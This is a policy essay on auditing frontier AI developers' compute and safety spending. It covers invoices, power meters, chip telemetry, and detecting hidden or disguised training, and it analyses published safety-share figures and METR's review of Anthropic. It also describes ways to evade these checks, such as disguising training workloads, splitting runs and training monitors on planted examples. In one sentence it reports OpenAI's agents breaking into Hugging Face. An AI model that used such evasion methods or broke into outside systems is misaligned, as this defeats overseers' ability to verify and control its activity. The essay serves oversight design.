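| The invoices and meter cover 75 days instead of 50 | Both | Daily figures from all three records |
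| Another customer shares the building | Meter | Separate readings for each customer |
| Engineers logged failed attempts under another project | Both | Crash reports and that project's logs |
| **Suspicious** | | |
| The developer left out a second training run | Both | The cloud company's own logs, and interviews with the engineers on duty |
| Someone deleted or filtered log entries | Both | Backups, and the hashes recorded at the start of the audit |
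| The developer labelled training as customer service | Both | Customer billing records for the same hours |
| The chips are newer and faster than declared | Meter | Serial numbers, and an inspection of randomly chosen racks |

The last explanation is easy to overlook because the chip-hours would be correct. If the 50,000 chips were GB200s, 60 million chip-hours would use about 125 GWh, which almost exactly matches the meter reading, and the developer would have had 2.5 times the computing capacity it declared.

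The auditor should check the dates and the position of the meter before suggesting any misconduct, since this takes perhaps a day. Suppose the cloud company's records then show that 24 million of the missing chip-hours were idle. The remaining 6 million could still produce about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the auditor should report them as unexplained.

Power meters can mislead too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), a RAND working paper on how states could check each other's AI development, warns that inspectors may have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators. It suggests comparing the meter readings with the site's cooling equipment and heat output.

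### From chip-hours to operations

Even if every chip-hour is in the logs, the chips may have done more than the developer declared. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to check this. The simplest is to calculate how many chip-hours the declared work would need if the developer ran it efficiently. The example's design formula gave 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take 40 million chip-hours at 50% utilisation. The developer logged 60 million because its chips achieved only about 35%, so a third of its legitimate use would look suspicious. But if the auditor accepted any utilisation the developer claimed, the developer could pass off hidden work as inefficiency. A reasonable compromise is to base the expected utilisation on results from similar clusters.

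Auditors could also estimate the number of operations from electricity use. This is difficult because the energy a chip uses per operation depends on its temperature, its clock speed, the precision of the numbers and how much data it moves. The same electricity reading could correspond to different numbers of operations in training and in serving customers, so auditors would still need to know which the chip was doing.

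The auditor can compare the pattern of power use over time with the pattern the declared job should produce. Baker and colleagues caution that a developer might fit a job into fewer chip-hours while keeping its usual power pattern, and use the saved hours for something else. They think outside sensors suit rules that can tolerate a small share of undeclared compute.

### Identifying training from power use

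During a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. Serving customers has no steady rhythm like this. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that can find the rhythm, even when it drifts, using a single meter that measures the whole site's power twice a second. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs, with a 1% false alarm rate.

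They also tested eight ways of hiding training. The most effective, varying the work in each training step by extreme amounts, hid it in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale tests, this disguise required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. The example's 60 million chip-hours would become 116 to 220 million, which would appear in the invoices. The results are promising, but they come from simulated power data, and other equipment with a regular cycle can cause false alarms.

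Sensors closer to the chips give more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded it for five seconds at a time. Their software distinguished training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Training was hardest to detect when it was disguised by mixing brief updates to a small part of the model with ordinary serving. Software not trained on this disguise detected it 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule for checking for the dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98%. The tests used only one chip, and an auditor would need physical access to install such probes.

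AI chips also have built-in counters for power, temperature, memory use and similar measures. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine of these counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models. They identified training with 98.2% accuracy overall, but only 43% to 87% on the hardest disguised work. About 3% of other work looked like training, so 1,000 jobs that involved no training would produce about 30 false alarms. Auditors should treat an alarm as a reason to look at the job more closely, not as a finding.

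This method needs no new equipment, but whoever controls the chips could forge the readings or replay old ones. It suits rented chips best, because the cloud company can read the counters without relying on its customer. A developer that owns its data centres would need tamper-resistant hardware before an auditor could trust its readings.

### What is ready to use

According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by a panel of independent scientists, outsiders can now or will soon be able to verify the amount of compute and how it is divided between training and serving. Some of the techniques the brief describes are meant for rival governments that would never show each other their code. A domestic auditor with a right to read code and job logs does not need most of those techniques.

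| Stage | Method | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Invoices confirmed by the supplier, ordinary electricity meters, samples of job logs | Each shows only declared or known sites |
| Usable now | Interviews and whistleblower channels | A small, loyal group could keep a secret |
| Usable now for some checks | Confidential computing, in which a chip runs agreed code on private data and reveals only the result | Probably not secure against the most capable states |
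| Ready for a trial | Chip counters read by a cloud company | Disguised work, false alarms |
| Research | Detecting training from a site's power meter or from probes on chips | Tests so far are simulated or on single chips |
| Research | Recording network traffic, or repeating part of a job elsewhere | New equipment, or access to secret code |

Two of the research methods would let an auditor test a declared job without watching it run. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a time-stamped hash of all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. If the auditor later questioned a job, the developer would have to show that the job matched this record. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes repeating part of a job in a data centre that both sides trust and comparing the results. Baker and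 colleagues note that a developer might invent records that pass such a test, so the auditor would also need to check the code and data further.

Experts disagree about how feasible it is to build verification into the chips themselves. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the most optimistic expect the technology to reach production at scale in two years at a cost of tens of millions of dollars, while others think it is impossible to build a system that rival states could rely on. An audit body that starts work in 2027 should therefore plan to use invoices, meters and logs.

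### Hard cases

A developer could split a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP equally between four cloud companies, each of which would see only 3 × 10²⁵, well below the American threshold. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out that one company can easily spot a run spread across its own sites, but that companies would have to share information to spot one spread between them. Splitting a run is also becoming easier. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites INTELLECT-1, a model trained on scattered computers that exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. An auditor can avoid much of the problem by starting from the developer's payments, which should reveal every supplier, and adding up the suppliers' invoices.

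**Data centres abroad.** The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers can rent capacity in another country to escape checks that depend on where chips are located. The payments should still appear in the corporate group's accounts, but a foreign supplier may refuse to answer an auditor's questions. The developer's contracts could require suppliers to cooperate with the audit. If a supplier still refuses, the auditor should list the chip-hours it supplied separately as unverified.

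**Compute owned by a parent company.** Google could lower DeepMind's reported total by recording some of the chips DeepMind uses as serving advertisements or search. Epoch AI estimates that Google had 3.4 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. Reclassifying a tenth of them would hide about 340,000, more than half of SpaceXAI's estimated total. The auditor therefore needs to see how the whole group's chips are allocated, to check that the shares for DeepMind, cloud customers and everything else add up to the full fleet.

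Developers also rent chips from one another. Since May 2026, Anthropic has rented all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which holds about 280,000 H100-equivalents. Both companies might count those chips, or neither might. A body that audits both can compare SpaceX's rental income with Anthropic's payments.

**Relabelled work.** Power readings can help catch training that a developer has labelled as serving customers. They are much less useful for catching synthetic data production, because its power draw looks like that of serving customers. Billing records are better evidence for this. If a developer logs 10 million chip-hours as serving customers in a week when customers bought only enough tokens to occupy 6 million, the auditor should ask who received the output of the other 4 million.

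**Undeclared sites.** None of these checks covers a data centre the auditor doesn't know about. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's operating AI chips at roughly 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which the five developers probably used less than half. A hidden cluster of 50,000 H100s would be 0.3% of the total.

Baker and colleagues suggest following random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, though chips already sold would be harder to trace. A large site also needs builders, electricians, suppliers and finance staff, any of whom might report it. Satellite images can help too. Epoch AI has used them to estimate when SpaceX's second Colossus site expanded.

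### Sampling, surprise checks and continuous reporting

Auditors can check a random sample of records, arrive without warning or receive data all the time.

| Approach | Cost | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling of stored records | Low: a few weeks of staff time | Sites and jobs missing from the list the auditor samples |
| Surprise visits | Moderate: travel, security clearance and staff on call | Anything that happens between visits |
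| Continuous reporting from a few meters | Moderate: equipment, installation and inspections | Small hidden jobs, disguised work and unmetered sites |
| Continuous reporting from every chip | High: possibly millions of sensors across the industry | Well-disguised work and unmetered sites |

A small sample can find a large hidden run. If 50,000 of a developer's million chips had taken part in one, a random sample of 60 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early proposal for monitoring training, proved that if chips regularly save snapshots of their work, a developer cannot lower the risk of detection by spreading a run over more chips for less time each. Sampling works only if the chips' records are genuine, and today's chips do not save such snapshots for an auditor.

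Surprise visits are less effective against short runs. Four visits on random days of the year would have a 45% chance of coinciding with a 50-day run, and twelve would have an 83% chance. A developer could more easily plan around visits on fixed dates by pausing the run for the day. Surprise visits are mainly useful for confirming physical facts, such as which chips are in the racks and whether anyone has bypassed a meter.

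Continuous reporting covers the whole period, but its cost depends on how much detail the auditor wants. Baker and colleagues expect that precise measurement might require a sensor for every chip, while one per rack would be cheaper but less accurate. For a yearly audit with quarterly returns, a sensible combination would be continuous readings from a few meters at each site, a random sample of jobs every quarter, and a surprise visit whenever the invoices, meter readings and logs differ by more than the auditor can explain. The body should also make a few random visits, so that a developer whose records always match cannot assume it will not be visited.

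## Measuring what a developer spends on safety

An auditor who has confirmed a developer's total compute can then ask how much of it went to safety. No developer has an agreed figure, partly because safety spending consists of money, staff time and compute, and the figure depends on which of these is measured.

Suppose a developer has 2,000 research staff who cost $1 million each a year, and 200 of them work on safety. It also spends $10 billion a year on research compute, of which the safety staff use $400 million. Safety accounts for 10% of the staff, 4% of the compute and 5% of the money ($600 million out of $12 billion). All three figures are accurate, so the company could advertise 10% while a critic quotes 4%.

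A low compute share is therefore weak evidence of neglect. The gap between the measures can also widen or narrow as AI takes over more of the research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the capital share of research spending, roughly the part spent on compute and equipment rather than wages. If the developer above doubled all its research compute, including the safety part, and hired nobody, its safety spending would rise from $600 million to $1 billion, but safety's share of spending would fall from 5% to about 4.5%.

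Safety spending is also hard to measure because much of the work serves both safety and the product. Safety researchers at OpenAI helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. The researchers wanted models to do what people intend, but the method also turned a text predictor into ChatGPT. An auditor could therefore defend counting the work as safety research, product development or both.

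### Five categories

An auditor can't remove this ambiguity, but can confine it by sorting the work into categories and reporting each one separately.

| Category | Work that counts | Borderline work | Useful records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Studying why models deceive people; interpretability, which examines a model's inner workings | Research that also makes products more reliable | Research notes, code and job logs |
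| Dangerous-capability testing | Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon | Ordinary tests of programming skill | Test plans and outside testers' invoices |
| Safety training of products | Training a model to refuse criminal requests | Training it to follow instructions | Training data and scoring rules |
| Monitoring | Watching the company's own AI agents; blocking dangerous requests from customers | Filters against spam and unpaid use | Monitoring software and serving logs |
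| Security | Protecting model weights from theft | Office IT; protecting trade secrets | Security budgets and staffing records |

Each job should go into only one category. Within a category, the auditor could separate work done mainly for safety from work that served safety and capability about equally, and publish the total with and without the second group. To tell them apart, the auditor could ask whether the company would have done the work even if it had made nobody safer. Planning documents can help answer this. If managers judged a project by programming scores or sales, it probably wasn't safety research, even if the company called it that.

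Security is the hardest category to interpret. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has built highly restricted computing clusters to make it harder for hackers to steal model weights and the company's underlying technology. This helps keep a dangerous model away from criminals, but it also protects the company's most valuable property. A company would pay for much of its security even if its models were harmless, so the report should exclude security from the main safety share and list it separately.

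The categories in Dean and Larsen's compute audit are only partly suited to measuring safety spending. They divide compute between serving customers, safeguard classifiers (software that checks for misuse), capabilities research, non-capabilities research and idle chips. Dean and Larsen aim to limit how fast models improve, so they classify research by whether it makes models more capable. Some non-capabilities research has nothing to do with safety. Westover and Sheffield, for example, allow that narrow product development may fall outside their definition of capability work. An auditor of safety spending would have to separate safety research from the rest of the non-capabilities category.

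### One developer, four shares

The share of compute that a developer is measured as spending on safety can vary severalfold, depending on which categories are counted and which total they are divided by. Suppose a developer uses 1,000 units of compute for research and 1,500 for serving customers in one quarter. The research compute includes 60 units for safety research and 70 for safety training of products. The serving compute includes 100 units for monitoring. The example leaves out capability testing and security.

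| What the share measures | Calculation | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research, out of all compute | 60 ÷ 2,500 | 2.4% |
| Safety research, out of research compute | 60 ÷ 1,000 | 6% |
| Safety research, safety training and monitoring, out of all compute | 230 ÷ 2,500 | 9.2% |
| Safety research and safety training, out of research compute | 130 ÷ 1,000 | 13% |

All four percentages are correct. Dividing all 230 units by the 1,000 units of research compute would give a fifth, 23%, but an auditor should reject it because the 230 includes 100 units of monitoring that are not part of the 1,000.

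A broad share can also hide a cut. Suppose that a year later the developer's serving compute has doubled to 3,000 units and its monitoring has grown to 260. Research compute and safety training are unchanged, but safety research has fallen from 60 units to 40. The broad share is now 370 out of 4,000, or 9.3%, slightly higher than before, even though safety research has fallen by a third. Safety research as a share of research compute has dropped from 6% to 4%. This narrower share is the best choice for a single headline figure, because growth in the number of customers doesn't affect it. But it leaves out monitoring, so the broad share should appear beside it.

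### Anthropic's figures for July 2026

Anthropic's published figure is closest to the second line of the table. The company estimated that safety work took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) describes this work as including alignment, interpretability and evaluations. The figure covers only research and development, so it doesn't measure the share of Anthropic's total compute used for safety.

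According to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, this estimate is conservative because Anthropic counted projects that served safety and capability equally as capability work. But that rule only covers ties, so a project that served safety slightly more than capability could presumably still count in full as safety work. An auditor would want to know how many projects were nearly tied and who classified them.

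Anthropic also acknowledged that there are no standard methods for such measurements, Business Today reports. In its own post, the company called the figures a snapshot and said it would expect them to change if developers coordinated on slowing down. Wheatley reports that it set out its methods so that other developers could take the same measurements, which would allow better comparisons.

Anthropic also gave a figure of 12%, and the press disagreed about what it measured. Soni at Reuters, Infobae and Business Today reported it as the safety share of the compute used for research done by AI itself. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead reported that AI-driven research made up 12% of all research compute. Ghaffary wrote in Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that 6% to 12% of computing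 resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research.

Soni's reading is much better supported. Two other outlets share it, and Ghaffary's range fits it. However, "monitoring" is too narrow a word for alignment and interpretability research. EconoTimes published its different version five weeks after the announcement.

If Soni is right, AI-driven work used at most about half of the research compute. Safety work within AI-driven research can't exceed all safety work, so 12% of the AI-driven compute must be no more than 6% of the total. If AI-driven research used a quarter of the compute, its safety work would account for 3 of the 6 percentage points, and the rest of the research would have a safety share of 4%. None of this follows on EconoTimes' reading. A sentence defining the numerator and the denominator would have prevented the confusion.

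### Why the published figures can't be ranked

OpenAI has published a larger percentage, but it measures the compute added by monitoring rather than the share of total compute spent on safety. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI said that a new monitoring system for its riskiest work added about 20% to the compute used by the work it covered. The company promised not to bill customers for it, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). To convert the 20% into a share of total compute, an auditor would need to know how much work the system covered. If a developer monitored 300 of its 1,000 units of research compute this way, it would need another 60 units, which is about 5.7% of the new total of 1,060.

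OpenAI told MIT Technology Review in 2026 that it had moved 5% to 10% of its compute to safety. The total share going to safety after the move depends on how much compute safety work had before. An auditor would have to establish that earlier amount, whether the percentage referred to research compute or all compute, and how long the move would last.

The figures for Anthropic's reassignment of staff to safety and security work also measure a change in safety staffing, not its overall level. Mathur reports that the first few dozen came mostly from the teams responsible for reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, and that the more than 100 to follow include some senior technical leaders. If each of 150 people cost $1 million a year, the total would be $150 million, or about a day and a half of Anthropic's spending on compute. That comparison probably understates the move's importance,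 since experienced researchers are harder to obtain than chips. Calculating a safety share would also require knowing how many people already worked on safety and how many researchers the company has.

The largest sum is the $1 billion or more that Anthropic and its evaluator Accenture each plan to invest over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year each. The money would pay for outside safety checks, which an auditor should count separately from spending on research into making models safer.

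| Announcement | Unit | Measured against | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023: 20% | Compute | Compute secured by that date | A promise |
| Anthropic, July 2026: 6% | Compute | Research compute in one week | A level |
| Anthropic, July 2026: 12% | Compute | Probably AI-driven research compute in the same week | A level |
| OpenAI, August 2026: about 20% | Compute | The work under monitoring | An added cost |
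| OpenAI, 2026: 5% to 10% | Compute | OpenAI's compute | A change |
| Anthropic, November 2026: dozens of staff, then over 100 | People | No total | A change |
| Anthropic and Accenture, September 2026: at least $1 billion each | Money | Five years | A plan |

The 20% overhead OpenAI announced and the 6% Anthropic announced could describe almost the same amount of compute. To compare the companies, an auditor would have to apply one definition to both companies' job logs for the same period.

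### OpenAI's 20% pledge

When OpenAI made its four-year pledge in July 2023, it also announced a new team, Superalignment, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his researchers had sometimes struggled for compute. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and that its compute had never come close to the pledged 20%. These accounts agree, but they come mostly from anonymous sources, and no outsider has published a check of the compute logs.

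Even with the logs, an auditor would have had trouble proving that OpenAI broke its promise. "Secured" could mean only chips already running, or it could include chips OpenAI had rented or ordered for later. OpenAI also didn't specify how it would spread the compute over the four years. The team might have been entitled to 20% of the chips every year, or to a total equal to 20% of one year's capacity, which averages 5% a year. OpenAI could have given the team very little for three years and promised the rest in the fourth, so an auditor could not have proved a clear breach before July 2027. And if other OpenAI teams did alignment research, the company could have argued that their compute counted toward the pledge.

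Because the pledge was a share of the compute OpenAI had at a fixed date, it shrank relative to the company's total as that total grew. If it covered a fifth of the 0.2 gigawatts OpenAI had at the end of 2023, it came to 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of the 1.9 gigawatts the company had two years later. If it meant 5% a year, it came to about 0.5%. People who remember the pledge as "20% of OpenAI's compute" therefore think it was much larger than it was.

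A promise that an auditor could check might read: "In every calendar quarter from 2027 to 2030, at least 10% of our research compute, in H100-equivalent hours, will go to safety research as the audit body defines it." This specifies the share, what it is a share of, the unit, the timing and who defines safety research. If the company were falling short, it and everyone else would find out within months.

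### Targets for the whole industry

Some researchers would set the same spending target for all developers. In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and their co-authors urged large technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. They considered this comparable to spending on capabilities. They cited an estimate that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety.

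A common target would put every developer under the same burden, whereas a developer that raises its safety spending alone may fall behind its rivals. A target of one third is also easy to remember, and a developer at 6% would miss it under almost any definition of safety spending.

The increase would be very large, though. A developer that uses 94 of every 100 units of research compute for capabilities and 6 for safety could bring safety to a third by moving about 27 units to it. To reach a third without cutting capability work, it would need 47 units for safety, nearly eight times as many as before. Safety teams might not have enough experienced people or good experiments to use that much compute well. The target applies to budgets rather than compute, so hiring would count towards it, but qualified people are scarce. Including "ethical use" would also widen the definition, since it could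 cover privacy, fairness and much ordinary legal compliance work.

A fixed share also doesn't vary with how dangerous a developer's work is. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, suggests a conditional rule in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*. Policymakers would specify which kinds of automated AI research were likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a developer crossed a threshold, policymakers would give it incentives to move resources from that research to spreading the use of existing AI or making automated research safer. This ties the burden to the risk, but it requires choosing the thresholds and detecting when a company crosses them. A developer could also move all of those resources into new applications without increasing its safety spending.

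Dean and Larsen would cap capabilities research instead. In a hypothetical disclosure published with their proposal, a developer uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 4% for non-capabilities research. After a reallocation, capabilities research gets 19% and non-capabilities research 11%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. Non-capabilities research goes from about 6% of all research compute to 37%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly build better successors, by a year. That estimate depends on assumptions about how fast AI can improve itself, which nobody has been able to test.

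A cap gives companies less reason to exaggerate their safety research, because they can comply by serving more customers. But they would have a stronger reason to disguise capability research as something else. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), which supports caps of this kind with medium confidence, has the auditor confirm how the company used the compute it declared and make sure it didn't hide any. Both checks matter for a safety share too. If the developer in the worked case hid 200 units of capability research, its true safety share would be 60 out of 1,200, or 5%, instead of 6%.

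In its first years, an audit body could ask each developer to set its own quarterly target instead of choosing between these targets itself. Each target would be worded as exactly as the sample pledge above, and the audit body would report whether the developer met it. Several years of these figures would also show legislators how much a developer can usefully expand its safety research in a year, which is the main thing they would need to know before setting a legal minimum.

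### What financial accounts reveal

Dean and Larsen recommend that developers first publish their compute shares as part of the safety framework required by California's SB 53, then move them as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as financial disclosures. A company that misleads investors can face lawsuits and penalties. Dean and Larsen expect that chief executives and boards would then check the figures much more carefully, to be sure they weren't lying.

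A developer's accounts currently contain little that an auditor of safety spending could use directly. American accounting rules require a company to disclose how much it spends on research and development, but not to break down the total by purpose. Safety spending is probably also split among several categories. Researchers' pay belongs under research and development, the cost of monitoring customers' requests may be part of the cost of revenue, and some security spending is likely to count as administration.

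thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, noted that Anthropic had filed its S-1, the prospectus that American companies must give the SEC before selling shares to the public. The form calls for audited accounts, management's explanation of the results, the main risks to the business and its important contracts. It has no item for safety spending, although a company can volunteer one.

| Question | What the accounts or prospectus must cover | What the rules let a company leave out |
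|---|---|---|
| How much does research cost? | Total research and development expense | The split between safety and capabilities |
| How much compute is it buying? | Important contracts and large commitments | Which projects will use the chips |
| What does it pay its staff? | The cost of share awards; more detail on pay from 2027 | The number and cost of safety staff |
| What could go wrong? | The main risks to investors | How much it spends to reduce each risk |

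thezvi relays a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin that includes Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of compute. Even the exact terms of every deal would not show whether the chips would train a new model, serve customers or test safeguards.

Starting with financial years that begin after 15 December 2026, American listed companies will have to show in their annual reports how much of each main expense consists of items such as employee pay and depreciation. Anthropic's accounts for 2027 should therefore help outsiders estimate the capital share that Chan and colleagues want to track. The estimate will be rough, because companies don't have to list the rent they pay to cloud providers separately.

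Financial audits may also be too imprecise for safety spending, because auditors look for errors large enough to influence an investor. If that threshold were 0.5% of revenue at a company with $50 billion in sales, auditors could treat a $250 million error as unimportant. If half of Anthropic's yearly compute bill, or roughly $20 billion, went to research, a 6% safety share of that research compute would be worth about $1.2 billion. A $250 million error would be about a fifth of that amount. Companies should therefore report safety figures in a separate schedule with a lower tolerance for error.

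Some costs of caution don't appear in any accounts. Dario Amodei has defended Anthropic's record by pointing to its delay of the Mythos model and its aggressive filtering of biological information, among other choices that thezvi agrees were expensive. The delay, like Anthropic's postponement of its next flagship model, mostly costs the company sales, and lost sales are not spending. Amodei also mentioned a gift of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. An audit report could describe these choices, but counting them as safety spending would make the total meaningless.

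### Relabelling, and spending without results

Once people judge developers by their safety share, some developers will raise it without doing more for safety. In the worked case, reclassifying 40 units of product research as safety research would raise the share from 6% to 10%. Dean and Larsen point out that misclassification can happen without explicit deception. Engineers may learn that a project gets chips more easily if its description mentions safety.

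To make this harder, Dean and Larsen propose that the company publish descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. The same method would work for safety projects. If a tenth of the compute labelled as safety work was really used for other work, 30 draws would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. Outside researchers could then argue about whether each description sounded like safety work.

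Timing can distort the share even if every label is right. If a pretraining run takes 500 of the 1,000 units of research compute and then ends, leaving its chips idle, the 60 units used for safety research rise from 6% to 12% of the research compute in use. Anthropic plans to try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of future systems. Safety researchers will be able to use the model once the company has cleared it for internal use, according to Mathur. A week chosen from that period could show an unusually high safety share. Reports should cover whole quarters, with weekly figures available to the auditor.

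Safety teams could also inflate the figure by running wasteful experiments, since a chip-hour counts whether or not anyone learns from it. Comparing the three measures can expose this. If compute per safety researcher tripled while the number of researchers stayed the same, the auditor should ask what the extra experiments were for. The company should also charge every team the same internal price for an hour on the same chip, so that it can't inflate its reported safety spending by billing safety teams at a higher rate.

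Dean and Larsen think additional measures could keep the error in a compute audit to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, the error in the worked case would be 150 units, more than the developer's safety research and safety training combined. An audit might therefore be accurate enough to show that capability research had fallen by half but too imprecise to confirm a safety share of 6%.

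A developer could also report its safety spending accurately and still fund research that achieves nothing, so an audit body should publish some results beside the spending. The best examples of such results so far come from monitoring. Infobae reports that Anthropic tracks how many of its agents' actions it monitors, how quickly, and how often a case goes to further review. In August 2026, its online monitors blocked over 21,000 of the more than a billion decisions made by its research and engineering agents, or about one in 47,000. Business Today adds that about 50 high-priority cases a week went to human reviewers.

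The number of blocked actions is hard to interpret by itself, because it would be low if the agents behaved well or if the monitors missed most bad behaviour. An auditor can distinguish these cases by planting harmful actions and counting how many the monitors catch. If the monitors caught 80 out of 100 one year and 95 the next, monitoring probably improved, regardless of how much the developer spent on it.

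Counts of repaired faults have a similar weakness. Mathur reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which does not show how many remain. Two teams searching independently could provide a rough estimate. If one team found 120 faults, the other found 100, and 60 were the same, the second team would have found half of the first team's faults. It would therefore probably have found about half of all the faults, which suggests a total of around 200. The teams would have found 160 between them, leaving about 40. The real number remaining is probably higher, because both teams would tend to find the easy ones.

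Companies can game results too, for instance by training monitors on the auditor's planted examples, so the auditor has to keep changing the examples. Basic research may take years to produce useful results, and some good projects will fail, so one bad year is a poor reason to cut a safety team's budget. Results are more useful for judging whether extra spending on monitoring or security is bringing improvements. They may also help determine whether automation speeds up capability research more than safety research, a question Chan and colleagues raise. In November METR assessed a related question, how much AI was accelerating research and development at Anthropic.

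### A reporting template

The template below would suit the quarterly return in the model clause. For each category of safety work, the developer reports compute in H100-equivalent hours, staff time in full-time equivalents and money in dollars. Several items come from Dean and Larsen's disclosure, including the sampled projects, the chip-conversion rates and the estimate of possible error. The third column contains the compute figures from the worked case.

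| Line | What the developer reports | Worked case | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | First and last day of the quarter | One quarter | No gap since the last report |
| All resources | Total compute, including idle chips, with conversion rates between chip types; total staff and spending | 2,500 | Invoices, meters, payroll and accounts |
| Research | Research compute, staff and spending | 1,000 | A sample of jobs labelled as serving customers |
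| Safety research | Compute, staff time and money | 60 | Code and notes for a sample of jobs |
| Dangerous-capability testing | The same, with payments to outside testers | — | Test plans and invoices |
| Safety training of products | The same | 70 | Training data and scoring rules |
| Monitoring | The same, divided between the company's own agents and customers | 100 | Which work the monitors covered |
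| Security | The same, outside the safety shares | — | Budgets and staffing records |
| Mixed work | Work that served safety and capability about equally, outside the safety shares | — | A second person's classification of a sample |
| Narrow safety share | Safety research ÷ research compute | 6% | The calculation |
| Broad safety share | Safety research, testing, safety training and monitoring ÷ all compute | 9.2% | The calculation |
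| Changes | Projects that moved between categories, and earlier shares recalculated to match | — | Whether most changes raised the share |
| Promises | The exact wording of each pledge, and progress towards it | — | The records behind the progress figure |
| Sampled projects | Descriptions of 30 safety projects | — | The random selection, and whether each description is accurate |
| Results | Planted actions caught, and faults found and fixed | — | The auditor's own tests |
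| Doubts | Known mistakes and missing records | — | An estimate of the error, and any disagreement with the company |

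## Publishing the findings

An auditor who confirms every line of that template could still leave the public uninformed if the developer controls what the auditor may publish. METR's two reports of 5 November 2026 on Anthropic are the best available example. METR spent eleven weeks inside the company but could publish only part of what it learned.

### What METR found

The longer of the two reports examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from using AI in research, and whether anything was likely to hold progress back. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's list of what it saw, which includes figures on compute, headcount, test scores, training efficiency and spending on AI agents, as well as staff surveys. The agreed scope of the interviews excluded the most sensitive topics, and in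 a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring this kind of acceleration collected data for METR and did some of the analysis. Their help probably saved weeks, but it also gave the company some influence over how METR understood the data.

METR's main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny, other analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are.

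Taking all its evidence together, including the index, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace, which would mean about sixteen months or three years of progress at that pace in a single year.

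Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that the company has not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Outsiders who tested only released models would have missed part of the acceleration.

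METR ruled out training compute as the cause of the acceleration because steady growth in compute, such as quadrupling every year, contributes to progress each year but does not explain why one year was faster than the last. METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from using AI in research. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's pace had doubled from 1 to 2, it would have reached only 1.2 without AI's help. METR called the 80% very uncertain and thought other causes had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025.

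Anthropic's employees gave much larger estimates. In informal Slack polls, they said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do.

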